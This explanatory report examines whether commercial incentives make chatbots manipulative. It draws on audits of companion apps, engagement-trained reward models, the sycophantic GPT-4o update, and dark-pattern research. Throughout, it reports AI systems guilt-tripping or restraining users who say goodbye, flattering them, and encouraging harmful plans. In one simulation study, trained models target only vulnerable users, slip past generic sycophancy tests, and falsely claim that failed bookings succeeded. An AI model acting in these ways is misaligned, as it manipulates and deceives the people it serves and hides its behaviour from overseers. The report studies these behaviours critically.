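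Persuasion with a label is the closest of the five conditions to a Sponsored Agent, and 55.5% of people in that condition chose a sponsored book. A Sponsored Agent should be easier to resist in one respect, because a ChatGPT user can leave the agent and ask ChatGPT for an independent comparison, while the participants had only one chatbot, which described both the sponsored books and their rivals. But the user has to think of doing this, and the agent and ChatGPT appear in the same app.

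A user may also tell an advertiser's agent more than she would tell a shop assistant. While looking for a mattress, she might mention that she has slept badly since her divorce. The business would see that message because she sent it directly. OpenAI's rule about sensitive topics concerns where ads appear, so it is unclear how it applies once a user has started a conversation with an advertiser.

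Meta's platforms already carry similar ads from Smartly, an advertising technology firm that now works with OpenAI. The ads open a separate window where people chat with a shopping agent. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* reports Smartly's claim that they produce five times as many sales as Meta's basic ads. The agent's effect is probably smaller than that figure implies, because Smartly sells the format and people who choose to chat with a shop are already more likely to buy.

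None of this research involved an emotional bond. The typical participant in the e-book experiment finished the study in about 11 minutes and had no history with the chatbot. Salvi and colleagues think repeated conversations could strengthen such persuasion by building trust, or weaken it by making people suspicious. Personalised praise was the only kind that clearly predicted success, and a companion chatbot that had comforted someone for a year would know far more about her than her taste in books.

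Future ads in ChatGPT may be less separate from the conversation. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026), published the day after the launch, called the ads "harmless enough" but noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. OpenAI now plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to do this. A native ad takes the form of the material around it, which in ChatGPT is conversation. OpenAI still promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, but it could keep that promise while giving more of the conversation to agents that work for someone else.

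## Does the pursuit of profit make chatbots manipulative?

The pursuit of profit probably does make some chatbots manipulative, though nobody has traced every step by which a company's revenue affects what its chatbot says. In an audit of five commercial companion apps, more than a third of the replies to users who said goodbye used a manipulative tactic. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people, partly because those who tried it had liked it and come back. Most worryingly, a chatbot could learn to recognise vulnerable users and manipulate only them, but so far this has happened only in simulations.

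Revenue can affect a chatbot's behaviour in three ways:

- **Deliberate design.** Someone at the company writes a manipulative tactic or asks for one.
- **Training.** The company rewards a model for approval or longer conversations, and the model learns whatever earns the reward.
- **Selection.** The company builds several versions of a chatbot and releases whichever keeps the most users.

Only deliberate design requires anyone to want a manipulative chatbot.

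### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app, which gives the software a last chance to keep them talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three collections of chats, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

The researchers audited six popular companion apps to see how they use that chance. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers read each reply to the goodbye. Manipulative tactics appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The rate across these five apps was 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives 43%, which does not match these counts. None of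 the 200 replies from the sixth app, Flourish, was manipulative. Flourish focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics in experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. The table shows how common each tactic was in the audit, how many messages people sent after receiving it, and how much it made people want to stop using an app.

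| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Further messages sent | Wish to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
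| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 46 |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. The test of people's wish to quit used a plainer neutral goodbye.)

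The message counts come from an experiment in which 1,161 people each chatted with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of the replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

The paper's best-known claim is that manipulative farewells increase engagement "by up to 14×", measured by the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye. Those who received the neutral reply sent 0.23 more messages on average, because most of them left. Those who were told that Jessie had one more thing to say sent 3.60. The difference, 3.37 messages, is a little over 14 times the baseline, but even a small increase is a large multiple of a baseline so close to zero. In absolute terms, people sent about three extra messages and stayed 82 seconds longer.

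The tactics work partly because people are polite to software, as they would be to a person. Most people who hear "one more thing" will ask what it is. Among people who kept chatting after any of the five tactics, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. One reassured a pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

Curiosity and anger best explained why people stayed. Replies that hinted at something unsaid made people curious, while more forceful replies made some angry enough to answer back. One wrote, "Are you threatening me?" Anger was linked to more messages and words but not to more time, which suggests that angry people replied quickly and then left.

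In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57, so enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat. The researchers assigned the farewells at random but could not assign emotions, so the evidence that the tactics keep people talking is stronger than the evidence for why they do.

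Guilt made no measurable difference, though people had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

Another 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app and reported how inclined they were to stop using it. Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure all made them more inclined to quit, so a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to avoid these tactics. But clinginess seems to put customers off more than manipulation does. The hint of one more thing, which kept people longest, did not increase the wish to quit, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The complaint that a user was leaving too soon did not clearly increase it either.

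### Who put the tactics there

The audit recorded what the chatbots wrote, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from developers' instructions or from training. Users may be responsible for some of the tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, many of them written by users. Some users may write or seek out a possessive boyfriend because they want a character who grabs their arm. This explanation fits Replika less well, since it presents itself as a single supportive companion and still used the tactics in 31% of its replies.

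The audit also shows that advertising, which some blame for the manipulation, cannot be the only cause. Replika and Character.AI carried no ads at the time, yet more than a quarter of their replies were manipulative. Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five. All five sold premium features and Flourish did not, which fits the idea that any revenue from engagement creates pressure to manipulate users. But Flourish is only one app, and the difference could be due to its focus on wellbeing rather than to how it makes money.

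The clearest example of a deliberate commercial choice is Replika's decision to start charging for erotic messages, made while it ran on OpenAI's technology. According to a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), distraught users then wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Charging for a feature is not manipulation in itself, but these users had already formed a bond with their companions before Replika introduced the charge.

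OpenAI staff argued over whether to keep supplying Replika, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm to users of such products "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### How a reward for conversation can teach manipulation

A company can end up with similar tactics without asking for them if it rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking. Chai's own researchers described how to build such a system in 2023, when the app had millions of daily users. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted a chatbot that people would find entertaining and return to. Their method worked like this:

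1. They collected 50 million excerpts from conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. For each one, they recorded what the user did next.
2. They labelled each reply as engaging or not. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least two more messages.
3. They trained a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict that label. Its score for a reply was its estimate of this probability:

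   score = P(user keeps talking | this reply and the conversation so far)

4. When a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies. The reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

A company can go further and retrain the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. Irvine and colleagues planned to do this later, but the system they tested only chose between drafts.

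Under the labelling rule, a polite goodbye usually counts as a failure, however kind it is, because the user then leaves. Suppose 100 people say goodnight. If the chatbot wishes them sweet dreams, 5 send at least two more messages, but if it mentions a secret it meant to share, 60 do. The reward model will score the two replies at about 0.05 and 0.60, so the chatbot will mention the secret.

The label also doesn't show why people continue. In the farewell experiment, some people sent more messages because they were angry, and a system that counts messages would record their complaints as a success.

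The method worked commercially. In live tests, it lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a 30-day test, the best version increased the share of users still active on the last day by 30%. (If 10 in 100 would have stayed without it, 13 did.)

Irvine and colleagues also tried labelling replies by whether users had pressed a button to ask for a different one. The table compares the results with those of a chatbot that had no reward model.

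| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies predicted to keep people talking produced the longest conversations, but choosing replies predicted to satisfy them did twice as much to bring them back. This is somewhat reassuring, because a company that wants loyal customers has a reason to care about satisfaction as well as conversation length. But satisfied users can still be manipulated, and those who enjoy flattery are unlikely to press the button to reject it.

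The study shows only that the pressure existed in a real product, because it did not measure manipulation. Two years later, Chai's chatbots had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five commercial apps. The company may have changed its methods by then, or its reward model may have scored entertaining replies higher than clingy ones. Either way, a company can optimise for engagement without producing the most manipulative chatbot on the market.

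### Models that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulations to test how manipulative this kind of training could make a chatbot. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other AI models played the users and gave feedback equivalent to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on this feedback and repeated the process several times.

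In one setting, users told the chatbot they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip but failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

This partly follows from the set-up, because the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers therefore ran a harder test in which only 2% of the users who confided in the chatbot approved of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details about them in the conversation, encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice.

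Training on user approval favours chatbots that are honest with most users but encourage those who prefer encouragement. Suppose 980 out of 1,000 users approve only of honest advice, and the other 20 approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets 980 thumbs-up, one that encourages everyone gets 20, and one that can tell the two groups apart gets all 1,000. An employee who read 50 of the third chatbot's conversations at random would see one bad one on average, and might take it for a glitch.

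The usual remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples barely helped in the confiding setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of their trips, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. The tests use generic questions, which would not trigger behaviour that depends on who is asking.

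None of these experiments involved real users. A company would also combine user ratings with many other signals, some of which would penalise encouraging drug use. However, harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had about three times as many parameters as the original model. Williams and colleagues also cite a study in which real people judged the answers. In that study, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

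El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern in a newer experiment, reported in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and harmful behaviour increased in nine out of ten comparisons. For example, the share of one model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to a still low 1.4%. In the exception, the other model's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original's 56% of the time, so the training worked on humans too, but it is less clear that dishonesty was the reason.

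### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Training and selection both contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory, which made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Because OpenAI made several changes together, no one can tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.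 *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly describes earlier evidence linking sycophancy to training on human preferences as mostly observational.

The flattering version came out of training and reached the public because OpenAI selected it over other versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers built many versions and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users to compare. One, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily.

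The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep talking and to praise the user. Staff even set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy, according to the Times. OpenAI, however, says that some testers found the model slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company put more weight on the positive user data than on its testers' doubts.

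Choosing between versions in this way can favour flattery even if nobody wants it. Ten versions might be equally clever and safe but differ slightly in how much they flatter. If flattery makes people a little more likely to return, the version with the highest return rate will probably be one of the most flattering. A test for flattery could catch this. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, but OpenAI had none among its checks before release. A short trial also overstates the appeal of warmth, which faded over a month in the British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots.

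Users complained almost immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release.

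The reversal was only partial, because the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and this was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its improvements in maths, science and coding. By then the company knew about the problem, so even people who think manipulation requires intent might hold it responsible for the flattery that remained.

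Too much agreement can harm people. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for designing language models around human wellbeing, describes how a chatbot that comforts someone who is losing touch with reality can end up endorsing their false beliefs. A user who fears that strangers are watching her may need reassurance, but a model trained to affirm people may tell her she is right. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. This does not prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, and the newspaper could not know how many people the chatbot had helped.

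It is harder to say how much the pursuit of profit influenced the update. ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, and extra messages from users on the free plan cost OpenAI money. But the company needed growth to justify its valuation to investors, and since 2023 it had tracked how often people came back. Its spokesperson told the Times that return visits show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is reasonable, since people do return to useful products, but some may have come back because it praised them.

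OpenAI's later decisions are mixed evidence. Its safety researchers had found in a study that the heaviest users fared worst, and suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea stalled for months, partly because some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. But GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less flattering and better at recognising distress.

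In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company's promise not to optimise for time spent did not rule out this goal.

### A model in which deception pays

In *Sweet Little Lies*, Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) use a mathematical model to ask whether a support chatbot gains from misleading its users. In the model, a user is either in a bad emotional state and needs support, or in a good one and does not. Only the chatbot knows which. It tells her that she is in a bad state or that she is fine, and she decides whether to keep talking. The chatbot gains whenever she stays. She gains if she stays when she needs support or leaves when she does not.

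Let p be the chance that she needs support, and x how sure she must be of this before she stays. If p is below x, she will leave unless the chatbot persuades her otherwise. Its best strategy is to tell everyone who needs support the truth, and to tell some of the people who are fine that they are not:

share of people who are fine but hear that they need support = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x

Suppose 30 out of 100 users need support, and each user will stay if she thinks she is at least 50% likely to need it. The formula gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.5/0.5, or about 43%, so the chatbot tells the 30 who need support that they do, and says the same to 30 of the 70 who are fine. Anyone who hears this has a 50% chance of needing support, which is just enough to make her stay. The chatbot keeps 60 users, twice as many as it would by telling the truth.

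The paper's most surprising conclusion is that this deception does not leave users worse off, but that is true only in comparison with a chatbot that tells them nothing. In the example, users get an average payoff of 0.35 with either chatbot. An honest chatbot would keep only the right people talking, which would raise the average payoff to 0.50. The deceptive chatbot deprives users of everything they could have gained from its knowledge, so the model supports the critics more than the paper suggests.

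Chatbots lie less to sceptical users, because a chatbot that lies too often loses its influence over them. Self-awareness also limits lying. If users can tell how they feel with 80% accuracy, a chatbot that still convinces those who feel fine can mislead only about 11% of the people who do not need support, down from 43%.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, users know how often the chatbot lies and adjust their beliefs perfectly, which no real user could do. Someone who trusted her chatbot completely would be easier to mislead. The chatbot also reads emotions without error. Each user makes only one decision, so the model leaves out dependence, reputation and cancelled subscriptions. Pahuja and colleagues acknowledge that trust could erode if users discovered the deception.

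### Whether the market rewards honesty

Defenders of the companies reply that manipulation is bad for business because customers who feel manipulated will cancel or switch to a rival, which is easy to do. The GPT-4o episode partly supports them, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days of the complaints. The farewell experiments also give them some support, since blatant tactics put people off, though the subtle hook did not.

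*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence for this reply. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. Some of those who talked to a chatbot got an ordinary one, and others got one instructed to be more sycophantic.

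The ordinary chatbot favoured whatever the person was already inclined to do, raising about 63% more arguments for it than against. Yet people who talked to it made less extreme choices than people who decided alone, apparently because it also mentioned points they had overlooked. Only 10% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted a moderating effect that large. The more sycophantic chatbot lost most of this benefit, but it did not make people more extreme than those who had no advice.

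People rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. The researchers also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024. If competition forced companies to make their chatbots more and more flattering, these tests should have shown a rise.

However, all 54 models favoured the user's own view. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to the amount of flattery users like best. If so, competition would limit flattery but not eliminate it. The decisions were also quite unemotional, and someone who asks whether to go back to an ex-boyfriend may want agreement more than someone choosing an investment. The people who tried HH preferred it, so customers do not reliably reject a more flattering chatbot.

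Competition can also make chatbots more manipulative. A company losing customers to a rival's more charming chatbot has a reason to make its own more charming. The "Code Orange" message, which urged staff to win users back after a safer model was poorly received, blamed "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen."

Subscriptions do not guarantee honesty either. Subscribers can cancel if they notice manipulation, but Replika, which sold subscriptions and carried no ads, still pressured users who tried to leave. A company can also combine subscriptions with advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a chatbot company with no competitors that sells plans with different amounts of advertising. In this model, ads pay for useful service for some people who would otherwise get none, but they also make the middle plans worse, which lets the company charge more for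 the ad-free plan without improving it.

In some cases in the model, users as a whole do best when a rule limits advertising without banning it, because some of the revenue improves the service. The model assumes that ads make a chatbot less useful, and it does not cover emotional manipulation. Another theoretical paper, *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), sets out conditions under which the most profitable design is also the best for society, which tends to happen when one design is much more profitable than the other. But the paper counts the company's subscription income as part of society's gain, so the best design for society is not necessarily the best for users.

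### Comparing business models

No published study appears to have compared how users fare under different business models. The farewell audit comes closest, but it compared what chatbots wrote rather than how users fared. A simple survey of PolyBuzz and Flourish users couldn't isolate the effect of the business model, because the people who choose each app probably differ in many other ways.

A randomised trial could avoid this. Researchers could train one version of a chatbot to maximise return visits and another to maximise how people feel a month later, then randomly assign half the volunteers to each. Both versions would start from the same model, so any difference in loneliness, spending or difficulty stopping use would come from the training goal. The trial would need safeguards, since the researchers would be deliberately building a chatbot that might manipulate people.

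Researchers could also study the effect of advertising, because OpenAI introduced ads in dozens of countries at different times during 2026. They could check whether ChatGPT's answers, or the wellbeing of people on its free plan, changed in each country when the ads arrived. They could then compare these changes with those for people in the same country on the more expensive plans, who see no ads. OpenAI has the conversations needed to check the answers, but outside researchers could check wellbeing only if they had surveyed the same people before the ads began.

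## Is manipulative persuasion becoming normal?

Manipulative tactics are common in companion apps, but nobody has shown that they are spreading. Users often miss the subtler tactics, though many object once they learn what a chatbot was trying to do. Companies openly compete for people's time and attachment, but few if any defend manipulation.

The word "normal" covers three claims that researchers can check separately:

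1. Manipulative tactics are common in products.
2. Users have stopped noticing the tactics or objecting to them.
3. Companies and institutions treat the tactics as ordinary practice.

A practice can be common without being accepted. Spam is common, for example, but people still resent it and email providers try to block it. To show that a practice is becoming normal, researchers also need to measure it more than once, and most studies on chatbots cover only a single point in time.

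### How common the tactics are in products

The best measurement over time is of warmth, not manipulation. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour across 100 models rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). GPT-4.1 scored one reply from each model to each of 100 prompts.

The increase is clear, but it relies on a single AI model's ratings and does not show that chatbots have become more manipulative. A chatbot that jokes about Monday mornings scores higher than one that doesn't, even though the joke does not bypass the user's judgement. Simulated emotion and claims of lived experience also raise the score, and these are closer to manipulation because they can give users a false idea of what they are talking to. Flattery has not clearly increased along with warmth, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no such trend after 2024.

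Several studies from 2026 look for manipulation more directly. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, describe 37 dark patterns for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. They collected patterns that other researchers had found in older technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in real products. Replika, for instance, rewards people for logging in every day. It also advertises that "millions" have met their AI soulmates, while smaller text says 10 million people have joined in total.

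The list shows what chatbots can do, but not how often they do it. Some entries are much milder than others, and Joshi and colleagues accept that a follow-up question at the end of an answer is sometimes helpful. They had no evidence that companies show ads to people when those people are vulnerable, which is one of the most worrying patterns on the list.

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, focuses on tactics that exploit people's urge to form and maintain relationships. Its examples come from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's conversations on Character.AI.

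| Pattern | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baiting | Starts arguments that draw the user in | Accuses the user of not "really" loving it |
| Isolating | Encourages the user to choose it over other people | Offers to help get the user's parents out of town |
| Manufacturing intimacy | Treats ordinary remarks as risky confessions | Describes itself as "blushing" |
| Endless coaxing | Ends each reply with a question or an offer | Suggests yet more ways to cook potatoes |
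| Soliciting care | Asks the user to look after it | "Please don't forget me" |
| Excessive validation | Praises the user whether or not she deserves it | Tells a user that giving up easily is a strength |
| Gaslighting | Makes the user doubt her own thoughts | Contradicts what a user says about herself |

One user noticed that arguments with a chatbot quickly used up the free messages, "and then you have to pay". This links a tactic directly to revenue, though it doesn't show that the company planned it. Many of the other links to profit are the researchers' ideas about what a company could do. They chose their examples to illustrate the patterns and did not count them.

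In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues selected five of the most popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi), recorded themselves using each one before and after subscribing, and counted every dark pattern they saw (*Playing Games with My Heart*, 2026). They found 276, with dozens in every app. In 87 cases the app hid or distorted information, and in 100 it skewed the user's choices, often with a large "subscribe" button and a tiny "X" to decline. The other 89 fit neither group. Paradot, for example, told the user it was creating memories, but when she clicked to see them, it showed her an offer to upgrade.

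Dark patterns are also common outside companion apps. An earlier audit, cited in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), found at least one dark pattern in 95% of popular mobile apps, with an average of seven. The five companion apps averaged 55, but the two teams used different methods and definitions, so the numbers can't be compared fairly. Much of what Rauh and colleagues found is ordinary pushy app design, which may matter more when users also confide in the product.

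General-purpose models are harder to assess. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that a test called DarkBench found dark patterns in roughly half of its conversations with 14 models. But DarkBench uses prompts written to provoke such behaviour, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

More people could encounter these tactics even if no app becomes more manipulative. The number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to a count that Rauh and colleagues cite. Repeating the audit of the five apps with the same method would show whether those apps are becoming more manipulative.

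### Whether users still notice and object

People miss a great deal. In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used scripted dark patterns. Although four of the five groups had help from a tool designed to alert them to manipulation, 80% of participants did not flag a single manipulative reply. They flagged sycophancy only 4% of the time, yet followed the chatbot's recommendation in 77% of those cases. (The chatbot did not always carry out the script properly, so some people may have had less to notice.)

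But people who fail to notice a tactic have not necessarily grown used to it. Shi's team came closer to studying this by showing 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily recognised false authority, commercial motives and intrusions on privacy. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for ordinary help, especially when concentrating on a task. Most resisted tactics they considered deceptive, but a few preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. In real life, people have no neutral reply to compare with, so they may notice even less.

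Trust may also stop people from looking for a motive. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 55% of people trust AI chatbots, while only about 34% trust AI companies. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that the gap appeared in three separate rounds of about 1,000 people each. Part of the gap may be due to wording, because the project asked whether people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, but whether they trusted companies "to do what is right".

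Many people trust their family doctor but not the company that owns the clinic, which can be reasonable because a doctor has professional duties and can refuse an order. A chatbot has no such independence, since the company trains it and writes its instructions. Someone who would ignore a leaflet from an AI company might still believe the same claim from its chatbot. The surveys do not test this, and trusting a chatbot is not the same as accepting manipulation from it.

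People can also mistake a developer's aims for the chatbot's own. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month to Day, a companion chatbot whose goals the researchers hid from them. "It has a mind of its own," one participant said. When the researchers revealed Day's goals and instructions, some people felt more in control, while others were disenchanted. The disenchanted participants had evidently not accepted being steered, because they had not known about it. The study was small, though, and Day was not selling anything.

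A larger experiment also found that people object when they learn of a hidden aim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a campaign's policy. Some first read the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to conceal its purpose. Compared with people who had only been told they were talking to an AI, they found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. But they were not clearly angrier, and the researchers warn that such disclosures may have less effect as people get used to them.

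Users sometimes object without any prompting. One person Hiniker and colleagues interviewed disliked how often her companion begged her not to abandon it, and in the farewell experiments the clingiest replies made people want to quit. Some people whom a chatbot had steered towards a sponsored book also gave it up once they learned why the chatbot had recommended it.

Attitudes to advertising are less clear, because people can dislike ads and still put up with them. In an Ipsos survey of 1,085 American adults, 63% agreed that ads would make them trust AI search results less and 24% disagreed, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*. Yet Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that most consumers would tolerate ads in return for free access. Compare the Cloud's *Inside the AI ad economy* reports Adblock Plus's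 claim to have blocked more than 25 million ads on ChatGPT since 30 April. But ad blockers work automatically, and many of its users may have installed it because of other websites.

The longest-running evidence suggests that familiarity has not made people more trusting. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveys consumers continuously, and its *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) finds that trust in AI is declining even as more people use it. AI ranks tenth for distrust among the 198 categories the company tracks. These results measure trust in an industry, and someone who distrusts AI companies may still not mind a chatbot that flatters her.

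Attitudes to companionship may change faster. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot every day for five days. Afterwards, participants found it more acceptable to seek care and friendship from chatbots. The largest change was in how acceptable they found sharing intimate information with AI. Every participant used a chatbot, so the change could partly come from answering the same questions twice or from thinking about relationships all week. People may also welcome a chatbot's friendship without accepting manipulation, although sharing more with it gives a manipulative company more information to use against them.

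No published study appears to have asked the same people over several years whether they find it acceptable for a chatbot to persuade them, plead with them or sell to them. A survey could show people a guilt-tripping farewell and a disguised recommendation each year, and ask whether they notice anything wrong before asking whether they mind. The answers would show whether people were becoming so used to these tactics that they no longer noticed them, or still noticed them but were coming to accept them.

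### Whether companies treat the tactics as ordinary

Advertising is already an ordinary part of the chatbot business. Forrester reports that Microsoft has supported ads in its chatbot since 2023 and that Google began testing them in AI Mode in May 2025, so OpenAI was not the first to introduce them. But the spread of labelled ads does not show that companies consider emotional pressure acceptable.

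There is better evidence that chatbot companies treat the pursuit of engagement as routine. Chai's researchers published a method of rewarding replies that keep people talking, and presented it as a technical improvement. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues studied encourage regular visits, some by having a character express worry about a user who has been away. In 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots*, Luria said that the incentives that encouraged dark patterns on social media have not changed. Pillay quotes Google DeepMind researchers, who wrote that developers have "many commercial incentives" to make AI more human-like.

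Manipulation can be hard to distinguish from marketing. Rauh and colleagues had two people assess each app, and the assessors disagreed roughly twice as often as usual over tactics that did not fit an existing category, such as some ads and a character who thanked the user for buying something. If researchers looking for manipulation can't agree on such cases, a designer with a sales target may well see nothing wrong with them.

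Shen and colleagues similarly suggest that human-like cues may be "a normalized practice" whose ethical problems designers do not recognise. This is plausible, but they studied users' posts and did not interview designers. Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who build and market chatbots about which tactics they consider acceptable. Chatbots on the market show what companies are willing to release, but staff may disapprove of a tactic a model picked up in training, or not know about it.

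Some companies have publicly moved the other way. OpenAI withdrew its most flattering model, and Anthropic has rejected advertising. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced ads in November 2024 but now appears to have paused them, according to Forrester, although its reasons are unclear. Governments also object to such tactics. The US Federal Trade Commission has condemned older dark patterns such as buried terms of use, and China has banned AI services that lead to emotional dependence.

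Even a measure meant to reduce overuse can contain a dark pattern. OpenAI added a pop-up to ChatGPT that suggests a break during long sessions. But Joshi and colleagues point out that "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the option to stop is a line of small text that reads "This was helpful". OpenAI may not have intended to discourage anyone from leaving. If its designers were following the usual practice of highlighting the option that keeps people in the app, the pop-up would be an example of how a manipulative design can become normal.

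## Which safeguards would separate support from selling?

No law yet fully separates emotional support from selling. California's Adam's Law, which takes effect in 2027, comes closest by limiting how companies can target ads at children based on what those children confide in a chatbot. Adults have much less protection. Most other chatbot laws require the software to identify itself as an AI or to help suicidal users, and they barely address its maker's commercial motives.

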